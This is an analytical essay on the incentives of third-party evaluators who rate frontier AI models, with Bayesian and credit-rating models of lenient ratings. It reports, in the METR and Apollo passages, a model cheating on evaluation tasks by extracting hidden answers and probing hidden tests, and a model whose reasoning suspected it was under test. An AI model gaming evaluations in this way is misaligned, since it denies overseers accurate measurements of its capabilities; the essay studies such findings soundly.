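# Incentives and biases of third-party evaluators who publish ratings of frontier AI models

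## Who rates frontier AI models and what a rating tells its reader

Third-party evaluators are organisations that test frontier AI models, the most capable ones, or the safety practices behind them, and report the results. They are separate from the developers, which are the companies that train the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A rating is any result an evaluator publishes, such as a percentage on a set of exam questions, a rank in a table, a letter grade, or a paragraph on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Capability ratings describe what a model can do, while safety ratings describe how dangerous it is or how well its developer manages the danger.

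Few people who rely on a rating, such as buyers and legislators, can check it, because developers hold the unreleased models, logs and incident records. Governments have nonetheless begun to rely on outside evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an Illinois law of July 2026 that requires large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028. In September 2026, executives of six American technology companies signed a White House document promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

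Evaluators depend on developers for access to models, sometimes for money, and often for permission to publish. They also have to satisfy donors and customers and protect their own reputations. People in the field disagree about whether these pressures bias the published ratings, and in which direction.

### The kinds of evaluator

The closest testing comes from small research groups that developers give access to models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of private evaluators, in a field that is still small. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, specialises in measuring how much work a model can do without help. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its latest results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that the skills useful for speeding up AI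 research were getting harder to measure. Apollo Research, in London, tests models for deception. It checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would fail on purpose when high scores might lead the developer to block its release or remove the skill through training. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

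Commercial testers work for customers. Vals AI scores models on legal, financial and other professional tasks, and a law firm can use those scores to choose software. Scale AI, which built its business on supplying training data to developers, also ranks models.

Public leaderboards overlap with both groups. The ARC Prize Foundation maintains ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments whose rules the player has to discover, and posts each model's score. LMArena ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. Anyone who can pay for a released model can run most public tests on it, and many people do. EvalEval's *A reporting layer*, a public database of test results, holds 134,652 distinct scores, 92% of them from third parties, but 78% of the results lack at least one set-up detail needed to run the test again.

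Governments have their own evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built a large testing team since November 2023, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026, NIST launched a programme of independent evaluations on blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Both institutes belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). Neither institute claims to certify anything, and UK AISI has said that its tests are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* cites that statement to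 argue against evaluation regimes in general, on the grounds that if testers cannot establish that a model is safe, a regime built on testing leaves the public to prove that it is dangerous.

Other groups grade companies without testing their models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, relies on public documents and a questionnaire. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave eight companies overall grades from C+ down to D-, and none got more than a D for its plans against catastrophic loss of control. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) keeps the same design and asks companies, among other things, how they arrange external testing before release. This kind of grader needs very little from the developer but cannot see whether a company does what its documents promise.

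These categories overlap. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations and marks twelve as partnerships with the developer. The three without company involvement all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. So the same evaluator, using much the same methods, can need a developer's consent to rate one model but not another, depending on whether the model can already be downloaded.

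### One evaluation from invitation to publication

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organisations on June 26, 2026. METR's evaluation of the model is a good example because METR disclosed so much about the terms of the evaluation.

OpenAI chose to have outsiders test Sol, which no law required, and chose which outsiders would do it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' written safety policies, gave OpenAI 25% on having third parties replicate its tests, because its policy provides for outside testing only where OpenAI considers it warranted. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, presents this discretion favorably, saying that developers engage assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Kalkar and colleagues write that developers largely dictate what gets assessed,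 who conducts the tests, who pays and what comes out. An evaluator that refuses a developer's terms gets no early access, so it cannot rate an unreleased model.

METR (2026) next signed a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI then supplied the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version without trained refusals. It also provided the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers), a setup guide for Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

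SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, examined Sol in the same weeks. One of its tasks was to design genetic sequences that evade the screening software of companies selling synthetic DNA. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the railfree variant set a record on that task, though its method would be awkward in practice. The version meant for launch refused to try. A tester with only the launch version would have learnt that the safeguard worked during the test, but not how well the model could do the task without it.

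The developer also decides how much time evaluators get. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, and got four. Under the standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Most evaluators also cannot see developers' live internal systems, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out, although OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to let some evaluators work inside their companies.

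METR then tested Sol to estimate its time horizon, METR's main measure, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the disputed runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

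Even without cheating, a score depends on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's best performance or worst behaviour. Much of that effort goes into the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory. According to OpenAI, when UK AISI raised the budget in one hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% without levelling off. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting the most out of its models and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex. This help probably improves the tests, but it also gives the company being tested some influence over how well they are done.

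METR still had to reach a judgement. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. With its own numbers so uncertain, it relied on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is the least conspicuous form of dependence in the whole sequence, and to my eye

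 the one that matters most, since it bears on the conclusion itself.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post before METR could publish it. METR wrote that it had an informal understanding that the review covered only confidentiality, and that it changed no conclusion or tone as a result. It added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. SecureBio's published principles allow developers to point out confidential business information but give them no authority to remove unfavourable findings. Developers have less control over publication once a model is public. For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that evaluators could publish without OpenAI's approval if they independently tested the released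 model.

METR's post appeared on the day of Sol's limited release. After that, the developer decides what to do with a finding. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* reviewed 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had made public and credited to the finding. This count would miss fixes that companies didn't announce, and there may well be some.

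### How much of the testing is external

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model, the tests run on it and its safeguards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it, and traced those organisations to their funders.

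Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, meaning that the developer tested its own model. The remaining 166 or so were external, a little over two per card. The same few evaluators work with multiple developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports these evaluators. The funding is significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce, but this doesn't show whether any funder has influenced a rating.

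The mapping's authors call it preliminary. They could count only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers also choose what goes into their system cards, so any outside test they leave out is missing from the data. The cards vary in detail, too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most thorough, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found useful details in each that the others lacked. The mapping also counts all tests equally, whether they are ten-minute quizzes or month-long attacks by experts.

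The 68% also doesn't describe AI evaluation in general. In EvalEval's database, outsiders account for an even larger majority, because it collects public benchmark scores, which they can produce by the thousand after release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 developer reports and 248 third-party sources on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and found that developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial. Developers do most of the testing reported in the documents that accompany a release, and those are the tests that can still affect the decision to release.

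### The two meanings of a high capability score

On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, and 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Readers who understand the ExploitBench score correctly can still draw different conclusions from it. A company that wants its software checked for holes will see a reason to buy the model, while a security official may see a reason to keep it away from the public.

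Developers use scores to market their models. Fortune (2026) compared a draft of a launch page for journalists with the live version and found that Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 had risen from 98.6% to 99.99%. OpenAI called such adjustments normal and cited the ARC Prize Foundation's independent figure of 99.9%, which the model reached with an especially powerful harness.

But a high score can also have drawbacks for a developer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts Sol in the "High" category for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, which calls for extra safeguards under OpenAI's policy. Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and OpenAI admits that they hinder some harmless users.

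Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have profited from somewhat frightening results, since a slightly scary model sounds like a powerful one. A developer that wants high marks for ability may therefore not always want low marks for danger. Leicht worries that evaluators will come to look like part of the publicity.

Whether a rating is "favourable" depends on who reads it and for what purpose. A time horizon of 270 hours for Sol would look impressive in an advertisement and alarming in a risk assessment, while 11.3 hours would look weak in the first and reassuring in the second. Poor elicitation similarly makes a model look both less capable and safer than it is. The meaning is clearer in a safety rating, where a lenient rating is more favourable to the developer than the evaluator's own evidence supports, and an overcautious one reports more danger than that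 evidence supports.

### What a pass or a flag is worth

A rating is informative to the extent that it should change a reasonable reader's beliefs about the model. Suppose, for example, that one model in five is dangerous and that an evaluator either passes or flags each model. An accurate evaluator might flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The accurate evaluator flags 180 of the dangerous models and 80 of the safe ones, so 180 of its 260 flags (69%) are correct. Of the 740 models it passes, 20 (2.7%) are dangerous. A reader who initially put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20% should revise that estimate substantially after either verdict.

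A lenient evaluator might flag 40% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones, and an overcautious one 99% and 60%. Both might have run the same tests as the first evaluator and differ only in how much evidence they want before raising a flag.

| Evaluator | Flags among dangerous models | Flags among safe models | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 10% | 2.7% | 69% |
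| Lenient | 40% | 2% | 13.3% | 83% |
| Overcautious | 99% | 60% | 0.6% | 29% |

A lenient evaluator's pass is weak evidence that a model is safe. It leaves the chance of danger at 13.3%, not far below the reader's initial estimate. A lenient evaluator's flag is stronger evidence than an accurate evaluator's, because an evaluator so reluctant to raise an alarm must have seen signs of danger. An overcautious evaluator's pass is strong evidence of safety, but its flag is weak evidence of danger because most of the models it flags are safe.

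The arithmetic uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest with odds. The reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the model is dangerous, then multiplies them by the rate at which dangerous models get the verdict divided by the rate at which safe models do. A verdict with a multiplier of 1 carries no information, because it leaves the odds unchanged. The accurate evaluator's flag has a multiplier of 90/10, or 9, which gives odds of 9 to 4. The multiplier is 20 for the lenient evaluator's flag and 1.65 for the overcautious evaluator's.

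What a flag means also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only one model in a hundred were dangerous, a model flagged by the accurate evaluator would have about an 8% chance of being dangerous, even though the evaluator's skill and honesty hadn't changed. People who disagree about how common dangerous models are will therefore interpret a flag differently, even when they trust the evaluator equally.

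All of this assumes that the reader knows which evaluator issued the verdict. A reader who mistakes the lenient evaluator for the accurate one will think a model that passed has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, when the chance is 13.3%. This mistake is easy to make with real evaluators, because nobody has a long list of frontier models known to have been dangerous or safe against which to check METR's or UK AISI's past verdicts. Readers have to guess these evaluators' error rates, and much of the evidence they have is the evaluators' incentives.

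## The view that dependence on developers makes ratings lenient

The most common view is that those incentives make evaluators lenient towards the companies they rate. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, applies this view to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that governments would license to check AI systems under several American laws and bills. In most of these schemes, the developer would choose and pay the IVO. Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, expects an IVO that hopes for repeat business to grade leniently, and adds that "a developer shopping among IVOs will find the one that does".

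People who favour independent verification organisations (IVOs) usually point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private certifier whose mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil answers that the people a UL-marked product could hurt are mostly its buyers, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to want a serious test. A rogue AI model, however, could break into the network of a company that has no dealings with the model's developer.

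Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue that many evaluators are small enough to become dependent on one developer's contracts. Some of their staff are likely to come from developers and hold shares they cannot sell yet, and others may later take jobs at companies they have tested. The paper cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. The firm earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie think such ties can weaken scrutiny even where nobody commits fraud. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators can depend on a developer even when it doesn't pay them, because the developer sets the terms whether it commissions an evaluation or only invites one.

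These arguments rely on incentives and comparisons with other industries, not on a known case of an AI evaluator changing a rating to please a developer. How convincing they are therefore depends a good deal on the strength of the incentives.

### When softening a finding pays

Suppose an evaluator has an unfavourable finding about a model. By softening it, the evaluator gains G, which could be the fee for the next evaluation or access to the next model. If readers find out, it loses a reputation worth V. If q is the probability that they find out, the expected loss is q times V, and an evaluator that cares only about its own position softens the finding when

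G > q × V.

Suppose the fee G is $2 million and V, all the future income and influence that come from being believed, is worth $45 million. If the chance of discovery q is 3%, the expected loss from softening a rating is $1.35 million, so the evaluator gains by softening it. If q is 5%, the expected loss is $2.25 million and the evaluator does better to report honestly. The break-even point is 2/45, or about 4.4%. Even a reputation worth more than twenty times the fee therefore doesn't deter softening if discovery is unlikely enough.

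People who hold this view have reasons to think that q is low in AI. Outsiders can catch a softened safety finding only if they see the results behind it, which often fall under a non-disclosure agreement, or if the model causes harm that people can trace to what the evaluator played down. Ambiguous results, such as METR's three time horizons for Sol, lower q further. An evaluator that picks the most convenient of several defensible readings has told no lie that anyone could later prove, and may not think it has softened anything. Kalkar and colleagues make a similar point, citing research on forensic experts to argue that a preferred result can unconsciously affect what an expert notices.

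G can also be larger than a fee. Connecticut's pilot scheme lets a developer use an IVO's certification as supporting evidence in civil cases. This makes a pass more valuable to the developer, which then has more reason to reward the IVO that grants it. Individual employees of an evaluator may also have more to gain from leniency than to lose, since one who wants a job at the developer would get all the benefit of being hired, while colleagues would bear most of the damage to the evaluator's reputation.

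The formula leaves out conscience. Many people will refuse to misreport a danger for any realistic fee, and some evaluators exist because their founders were worried about AI. Adding a term for the discomfort of lying would make the formula predict less leniency. The term would have the least effect where the evidence is ambiguous, because evaluators can be lenient there without feeling that they are lying.

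### What the credit-rating model adds

The condition is a simple version of one derived by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2012) for credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate. *The Credit Ratings Game*, their paper, explains where q and G come from.

In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with some fixed probability. The agency runs a test of known accuracy and proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it chooses to publish that rating. No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns a fee only when it proposes a good one. If the investment defaults, investors learn the agency's test result, and if it was bad, they ignore the agency from then on. The authors admit that this last assumption is somewhat extreme.

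An agency that sees a bad result and reports a good one therefore gets caught only if the test was right and the investment then defaults. If the test is right 90% of the time and bad investments default 10% of the time, the chance of getting caught, q, is 0.9 times 0.1, or 9%, and the agency in the example above would stay honest. If bad investments default only 3% of the time, q falls to 2.7% and the same agency inflates its rating. The model therefore predicts more inflation when failures are rare, as in a boom.

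G depends on how many investors take ratings at face value. Others in the model understand the agency's incentives, and an agency that calls everything good tells them nothing (its verdict has a multiplier of 1). Issuers therefore pay for a good rating only because trusting investors buy more. Suppose an issuer with no rating could sell one unit to every investor and earn $6 million. Investors who believe a good rating buy two units each, which would bring in $10 million if all of them believed it. If 80% do, the issuer earns $8 million with the rating and will pay up to $2 million for it. If 90% do, it earns $9 million and will pay up to $3 million. With V at $45 million and q at 5% in both markets, the agency is honest in the first and inflates in the second. Once it inflates, the combined gains of issuers, investors and agency are smaller than if no agency existed.

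Three further results matter for AI. Credit rating agencies are more prone to inflate the ratings of large or repeat issuers, and frontier AI has so few developers that almost every client is both large and a repeat customer. More accurate tests could either reduce or increase inflation, because they make a false rating easier to expose but also make a good rating more valuable to those who believe it. Inflation is also more likely when readers are trusting and failures are rare. Both conditions largely hold for safety ratings of unreleased models, because few readers can check such a rating and the disasters it concerns are expected to be rare. Capability scores on released models fit these conditions much less well, because outsiders can soon repeat the test.

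The analogy with bond ratings is weaker on payment. A bond issuer could see the rating before deciding whether to pay for it. An AI evaluator with a contract or an access agreement has already secured this year's reward, so its G is the chance of being invited back. That chance makes a rating more lenient only if the evaluator expects a bad report to reduce it.

Credit rating at least provides cases of this behaviour. The 2009 version of *The Credit Ratings Game* cites a survey by the CFA Institute, a professional body for finance, in which 11% of 1,940 respondents said they had seen an agency change a rating under outside pressure. It also quotes an internal email in which a senior manager at an agency wrote that colleagues had disagreed over a rating matter "because they believed it would negatively impact business". Because the survey records only what respondents say they saw, it does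 not show how many ratings changed. Later studies measure the effect of payment more directly.

### Softer wording, easier questions, gentler evaluators

The condition describes an evaluator whose published ratings differ from what it knows. Ratings can also be lenient because evaluators ask easier questions, or because developers invite more lenient evaluators. Each of these three causes leaves different evidence, and a remedy for one may not affect the others.

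Evaluators can soften their conclusions after the measurements are done. During the boom, rating agencies often adjusted the output of their credit models before settling on a rating, and Bolton and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang which found that the adjustments tended to raise ratings. An AI evaluator has the same opportunity when it turns scores into a paragraph about risk. "We found no evidence that the model can do this" and "we could not rule out that the model can do this" may both be true of the same results, but they leave readers with quite different impressions. Publishing the results beside the judgement raises q, because readers can then see the gap. METR did this for Sol by printing all three time horizons and describing the cheating, which gave readers much of what they would need to dispute its conclusion.

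An evaluator that favors a developer by asking easier questions is harder to catch, because everything in its report can be accurate. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) raises concerns about companies that sell training data to developers and also rank the developers' models on private tests. Its main example is Scale AI, which listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. Such a company has a financial reason to build tests around its clients' strengths, and outsiders cannot inspect the questions.

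Bansal and Maini also tested whether the double role could distort rankings when everyone acts in good faith. They used two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to play the expert staff of two rival data companies. Each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a third model, from Mistral, on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers 49.3% of the time, while Claude preferred it 60.9% of the time. On the rating scale used for chess players and model leaderboards, GPT-4o's judgments put the copy trained on its own answers 7 points ahead, and Claude's put the copy trained on its own answers 81 points ahead.

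Neither judge had seen privileged information or had any motive to favour a client, so a difference this size came from taste alone. The experiment involved only one pair of judges, both AI models standing in for human experts, and it can't show which judge was closer to the truth. Bansal and Maini say they do not see the effect in Scale AI's actual rankings, but they have established that a company can tilt a leaderboard towards its clients while following its own rules honestly.

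Bias in the choice of questions can also affect a whole field. Kalkar and colleagues complain that developers' priorities shape the questions evaluators ask. Their example is a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most harm from AI in hiring, schools or public services would never meet that threshold. But some narrow questions are among the hardest an evaluator can ask, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a bad result there would hurt the developer far more than a poor mark for reliability. The complaint therefore shows that ratings leave out a lot of harm, but it is weaker evidence that they are lenient about the harm they cover.

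Ratings can become lenient without anyone being dishonest, because developers choose who evaluates their models. The accurate, lenient and overcautious evaluators in the earlier table flag 90%, 40% and 99% of dangerous models, and each could sincerely believe that its own standard of evidence is the right one. If evaluators were assigned at random, they would flag about 76% of dangerous models overall, and a model that passed would have a 7.2% chance of being dangerous. If developers always chose the most lenient evaluator, that evaluator would flag only 40% of dangerous models, and the chance that a passing model was dangerous would rise to 13.3%. Concern for reputation would not prevent this either, because no evaluator is hiding a finding that someone could discover. Over time, the lenient evaluator also gets the contracts, experience and recruits, and the strict ones may close.

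Weil's argument relies most on developers' power to choose their auditors. He concedes that fear for their reputation and licence gives auditors some reason to be rigorous, but he expects this power to overwhelm it. That requires several competent evaluators and a developer who can tell in advance which of them is lenient. Few groups can currently test a frontier model for biological or cyber risk at all, and a developer that wants to find dangerous faults before its customers do has some reason to choose a strict evaluator. Selection for leniency should get stronger as the number of licensed evaluators grows. A developer could also collect several ratings and publish the best, which is a separate problem of competition.

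### Who has to prove what

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to third-party evaluation even if every rating is accurate. Its author advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI. Leading AI scientists have warned of extinction but disagree about how likely it is and how to make advanced systems safe. When experts are that uncertain about a danger that large, the author argues, developers should have to prove that their research will not kill everyone before they continue. Evaluators work from the opposite presumption, that a developer may go ahead until a third party shows that a particular model is dangerous. In the author's view, evaluators are therefore using charitable and public money to do developers a favour.

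In the earlier example, the accurate evaluator passed 740 of 1,000 models, and each model that passed still had a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. If the rule is "release unless flagged", all 740 are released. If the rule is "release only when the chance of danger is below 1%", none of them are. The ratings are the same in both cases, and they aren't lenient, because they match the evaluator's evidence. The first rule favours the developer, but it wasn't written by the evaluator.

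Evaluators can reply that they never claimed to certify anything, and UK AISI's disclaimer supports this. METR's chief executive said in an interview, quoted by the ControlAI adviser, that METR's work up to then did not amount to "meaningful oversight", partly because non-disclosure agreements left it with no formal authority to raise an alarm. This reply is a good answer to the charge of misleading the public, but it partly concedes the argument about the burden of proof, because if nobody certifies that models are safe, developers are releasing models that nobody has shown to be safe.

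Readers make the better defence in their replies to the essay. One points out that in common-law countries an activity is lawful until somebody persuades legislators to restrict it, so the public carried this burden before any evaluator existed. The same reader adds that American drug companies did not have to prove both safety and efficacy before selling a drug until 1962, after a public disaster and decades of weaker laws had prepared the way. Another argues that legislators find it easier to require tests that somebody already knows how to run. If these readers are right, evaluators help to eventually move the burden to developers. The essay claims instead that evaluation has drawn money and attention away from regulation. That may be true, but the author gives no measure of it.

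The author also knows of no case in which an outside evaluation blocked, delayed or constrained a release. The Belfer Center's figures suggest that evaluators have only slightly more influence than that. Of 179 findings of significant risk, 25 got a specific and proportionate public response, and such a response can fall far short of stopping a model.

Evaluators control how they word an inconclusive result. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper outcome of an evaluation, so that a developer cannot gain by withholding information. An evaluator that used this verdict freely would return some of the burden of proof to the developer without waiting for a new law. In its report on Sol, METR judged that the model fell short of the "Critical" level even though it considered none of its three time-horizon estimates robust. That conclusion may well be correct, but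 a reader who thinks developers should have to prove safety would have preferred METR to say that its main measurement was inconclusive.

### Evaluators that take no payment

One objection to this view is that much outside testing involves no fee. Taxpayers fund UK AISI, and the ControlAI adviser, a critic of evaluators, says that evaluators test models for free. If G is only a fee, then it is zero for these groups, and the condition implies that they will report honestly however small the chance of discovery.

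The reply is that access, like money, is valuable to evaluators. Early access to frontier models distinguishes METR or Apollo Research from outsiders who can only buy public access, and it helps them attract donors and staff. The adviser observes that evaluators list developers as "partners" on their home pages and treat the number of partners as a sign of success. The adviser also says insiders have reported that they cannot criticise developers publicly for fear of losing access. This is anonymous testimony relayed by an opponent, so it should not carry much weight alone, but it is what we would expect if the softening condition holds.

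Access may even tempt a conscientious evaluator more than money would. An evaluator who believes that next year's test could prevent a catastrophe has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the developer until then, and can see softening one sentence as a minor concession. This kind of G is larger for evaluators who believe more sincerely in their work.

But a developer can't use access to influence an evaluator quite as it would use a fee. If it shuts out a well-known evaluator after a harsh report, journalists and legislators may notice, and it loses a tester whose approval was valuable. It also can't cut off access to a model that anyone can download. If dependence on access makes evaluators lenient, the same evaluator should be harsher about models it can test freely than about models it needs permission to test. METR's three evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models without company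 involvement could help test this, although three is a small number, and those models differ from OpenAI's in ability as well as in how METR obtained them.

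## The view that reputation keeps evaluators honest

Even if evaluators soften findings whenever the gain exceeds the expected loss of reputation, their defenders can still expect honest ratings, because they think the loss would be enormous. OpenAI can test its own models more cheaply than any outsider can, but it needs an outside evaluator to produce a result that a sceptical buyer or legislator will believe. If readers caught METR softening a report for OpenAI, METR's next favourable report would be useless to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and every other developer that had given METR access to its models. A developer that pressed for softer wording would therefore risk losing the credibility it wanted from the evaluation.

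Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, formalize this argument for credit ratings. In their model, reputation is enough to make ratings reflect sound assessments of creditworthiness, though one distortion remains because issuers don't have to reveal the ratings they buy. They reject the common view that ratings lost their value once issuers began to pay for them.

Evaluators' policies suggest that they take the argument seriously. METR is funded by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies, and refuses gifts made by their employees or at their direction. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove, and it acknowledges that developers provide one large benefit, free use of their models. The rule on gifts seems to have become stricter. In a fundraising post, Beth Barnes of METR wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies,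 excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding.

According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, turns down other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. METR and Apollo disagree about fees, but both have given up money to protect their reputations.

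Policies are easy to write, so publishing inconvenient results is better evidence of an evaluator's honesty. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. The result was in some tension with METR's own research on how fast AI was improving, and many of its staff believed that AI was advancing quickly. METR (2025) considered a chart title saying only that programmers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, a finding with stronger statistical support. It put the slowdown in the title anyway, because the study had measured a real effect. METR says it generally puts accuracy first, "even when that means giving up opportunities to have more influence".

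That result undercut METR's own outlook more than it hurt any particular developer. A harder test came in November 2026, the month Anthropic planned to sell its shares to the public. Scripps News reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's AI development. Two months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had named METR as a suitable evaluator to work inside AI companies, so METR had much to lose by offending Anthropic. The test was still fairly mild. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and investors may welcome news that a company is improving its models about twice as fast as a year before.

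### What a good name is worth

The earlier example put the value of an evaluator's reputation, V, at $45 million. That figure comes from two assumptions. Suppose honesty earns the evaluator a surplus of $5 million a year, meaning income and influence beyond what its people could get by doing something else. Suppose also that next year's money counts 90% as much as this year's. Next year's surplus is then worth $4.5 million today, the following year's $4.05 million, and so on:

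V = 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.9³ + … = 5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 45.

A shorter calculation also gives $45 million. A year from now the evaluator will collect $5 million and still have a reputation worth V, so V = 0.9 × (5 + V). An evaluator that loses its reputation loses this whole stream of future surpluses. Small changes in patience therefore make a large difference, as the table shows for an evaluator that could gain $2 million by softening a finding.

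| Weight on next year's money | V | Expected loss if the chance of discovery is 3% | Chance of discovery at which honesty starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $20 million | $0.6 million | 10% |
| 90% | $45 million | $1.35 million | 4.4% |
| 95% | $95 million | $2.85 million | 2.1% |

At a 3% chance of discovery, the evaluator that softened its finding at 90% reports honestly at 95%, even though its character and the developer's offer are the same.

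The weight must also account for the chance that the evaluator won't exist next year. If a patient evaluator with a weight of 95% faces a 5% chance each year that its donors leave or a government agency takes over its work, its effective weight is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. That lowers V to roughly $46 million and makes softening profitable again.

Slow discovery has a similar effect, since the evaluator keeps earning its surplus until somebody exposes it. If exposure takes seven years, the expected loss of $2.85 million has a present value of $1.99 million, just under the $2 million gain.

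Nobody knows V for a real evaluator. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, which gives some idea of how much money a trusted evaluator can attract. But most of that money will presumably go on staff and computing, so it isn't surplus in the formula's sense.

### Trust that an evaluator can spend

After the 2008 financial crisis, critics accused credit rating agencies of deliberately giving lax ratings to securities built from risky mortgages. The agencies replied that this would have put their reputations at too much risk. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) examined this argument in a formal model and found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When those ratings become a major source of income,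 the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates them every time.

Other income matters because an exposed agency can lose all its business, while it gains from leniency only on the products whose ratings it inflates. At a 5% chance of discovery, the evaluator in the earlier example turns down a $2 million gain from leniency. Suppose demand for safety ratings booms, raising the evaluator's surplus from $5 million to $8 million a year and tripling the gain from leniency to $6 million. V rises to $72 million and the expected loss to $3.6 million, but that is less than the gain, so the evaluator profits from softening its ratings. If the extra surplus had come from unrelated research grants, the gain would have stayed at $2 million and the evaluator would have remained honest.

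The agency with the best reputation is the one that always inflates, because it can sell a false rating for much more than an agency nobody trusts, and another year of honesty would add very little to its reputation. An agency can therefore profit from building up trust and then using it to sell inflated ratings.

As evidence, Mathis and colleagues show that the three main agencies gave AAA, the top grade, to a growing share of subprime mortgage securities over eight years, other things being equal. This fits their model, but it could also have happened if the agencies had sincerely misjudged a housing boom.

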